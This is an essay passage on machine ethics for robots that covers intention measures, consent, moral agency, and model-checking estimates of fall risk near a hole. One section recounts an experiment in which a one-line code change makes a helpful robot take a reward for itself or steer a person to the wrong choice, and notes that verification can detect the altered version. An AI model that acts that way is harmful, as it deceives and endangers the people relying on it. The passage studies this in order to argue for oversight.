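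Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour does not reveal what an agent believed, and they claim only incomplete evidence of intention. Their method also needs a correct model of the surroundings and access to the agent's policy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) later extended the quotient to events described by logical formulas, which makes it more widely applicable but does not distinguish malice from indifference. The quotient is more convincing as a measure of how close a robot's policy comes to the most dangerous one available, which could help an investigator tell a careless design from an unavoidable accident.

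### Duties, consent and moral agency

If a robot grabbed everybody within three metres of the hole and carried them away, the probability of someone falling in would be very low, whether or not people had agreed to be moved. The modeller could add a label for restraint without consent and require its probability to be 0. This works for duties that concern events in the model, but the modeller must still decide which duties deserve an absolute limit and what counts as consent from somebody who is confused or afraid.

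Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar problem with counting deaths. Five patients each need a different organ, and a hospital could save them all by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. Counting deaths favours killing him. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by taking everyone's current state of health as the default, so that killing Billy harms him and letting the patients die harms nobody. That gives the answer most people want, but their reasoning leaves out Billy's refusal, which many would consider the main point.

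Sharkey argues, more basically, that stopping somebody from falling into a hole is a matter of safety, not ethics. She thinks moral competence is needed when the right answer is ambiguous and depends on understanding a social situation, as when a robot teacher has to judge a child's behaviour. The programmers of the 2014 robot had fixed its preferences in advance. Its programming even caused it to dither between two people, which looked like indecision over a dilemma.

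She also reports a stricter test from Miller and colleagues, who would call a decision ethical only if the machine can reconsider it afterwards and reprogram itself to do better. The 2014 robot kept no record of past decisions. She worries that words like "ethical" encourage people to blame the machine. She holds that responsibility stays with the humans who build and deploy a robot, and that they should keep robots out of roles that require moral understanding.

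A low probability of harm does not show that a robot is a moral agent, because one can calculate it for any object that affects people. The philosopher James Moor calls such objects "ethical impact agents". Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* adds knives, and puts the blunt plastic knife from an airline meal in Moor's next category, for things designed to avoid bad effects. A fence around a hole would also belong in that category, and nobody would call it a moral agent even though it could bring the probability of a fall close to 0.

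The builders have claimed less than the word "ethical" suggests. Winfield once wrote that robots cannot be ethical. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he said he had changed his mind, but claimed only a "minimally ethical" robot that probably would not satisfy a moral philosopher. He hoped that being minimally ethical might help users trust the robot. Poulsen et al. (2019), machine ethicists replying to another critique of the field, disagree about the reasons for building artificial moral agents but agree that studying them has considerable scientific value. Sharkey partly agrees, since she expects attempts to program ethics to improve our understanding of it.

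### Turning a filter to bad ends

The same machinery can also be used to harm people deliberately. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had two NAO robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for a person and walked towards one of two floor positions that served as buttons, without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew the correct button and could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. About once a second, it predicted the outcome of each option.

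The ethical version of the robot chose the option that left the person furthest from the wrong button, so it pointed her to the correct one when she was heading for the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code. When that line used the robot's own result instead of the person's, the robot took the correct button for itself. When it put a minus sign in front of the person's result, the robot sent her to the wrong button whenever she was heading for the correct one. They conclude that engineers alone cannot prevent such misuse, and that preventing it will require governance backed by legislation.

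Probabilistic model checking has the same double use. Changing "min" to "max" in the equation for the safest policy gives the most harmful one. But a check could also detect the altered robot. If the person always follows the robot's pointing, adding the minus sign raises the probability that she ends up at the wrong button from 0 to 1. Somebody would have to check the version that is running, since a result for an earlier version doesn't show how the current one behaves.

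### What the estimates can still do

Refuting a claim that a robot protects people takes less evidence than certifying the robot as ethical. Dennis and colleagues conclude that their filter selects actions that keep humans out of harm's way "if it can do so". The probability of 0.719 for person 2 shows how much depends on that condition. One such result is enough to refute a general claim that the modelled robot protects the people around it. People can accept this refutation without settling on a moral theory, as long as they agree that falling into the hole is bad.

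The same result showed that one person will bear all the risk, a side effect that nobody had written into the rules. It can't be seen in the ranking or the severity scores. The cause is the routine that picks the square nearest the goal, and a reviewer of the ethical rules might never have examined that routine.

Estimates can also help people who disagree about ethics compare designs. At q = 0.5, switching from the late trigger to the early one means 50 fewer falls and 50 more collisions per 100 people. Someone who thinks a robot must never touch a person without consent may still prefer the late trigger, but will have to defend accepting the 50 additional falls.
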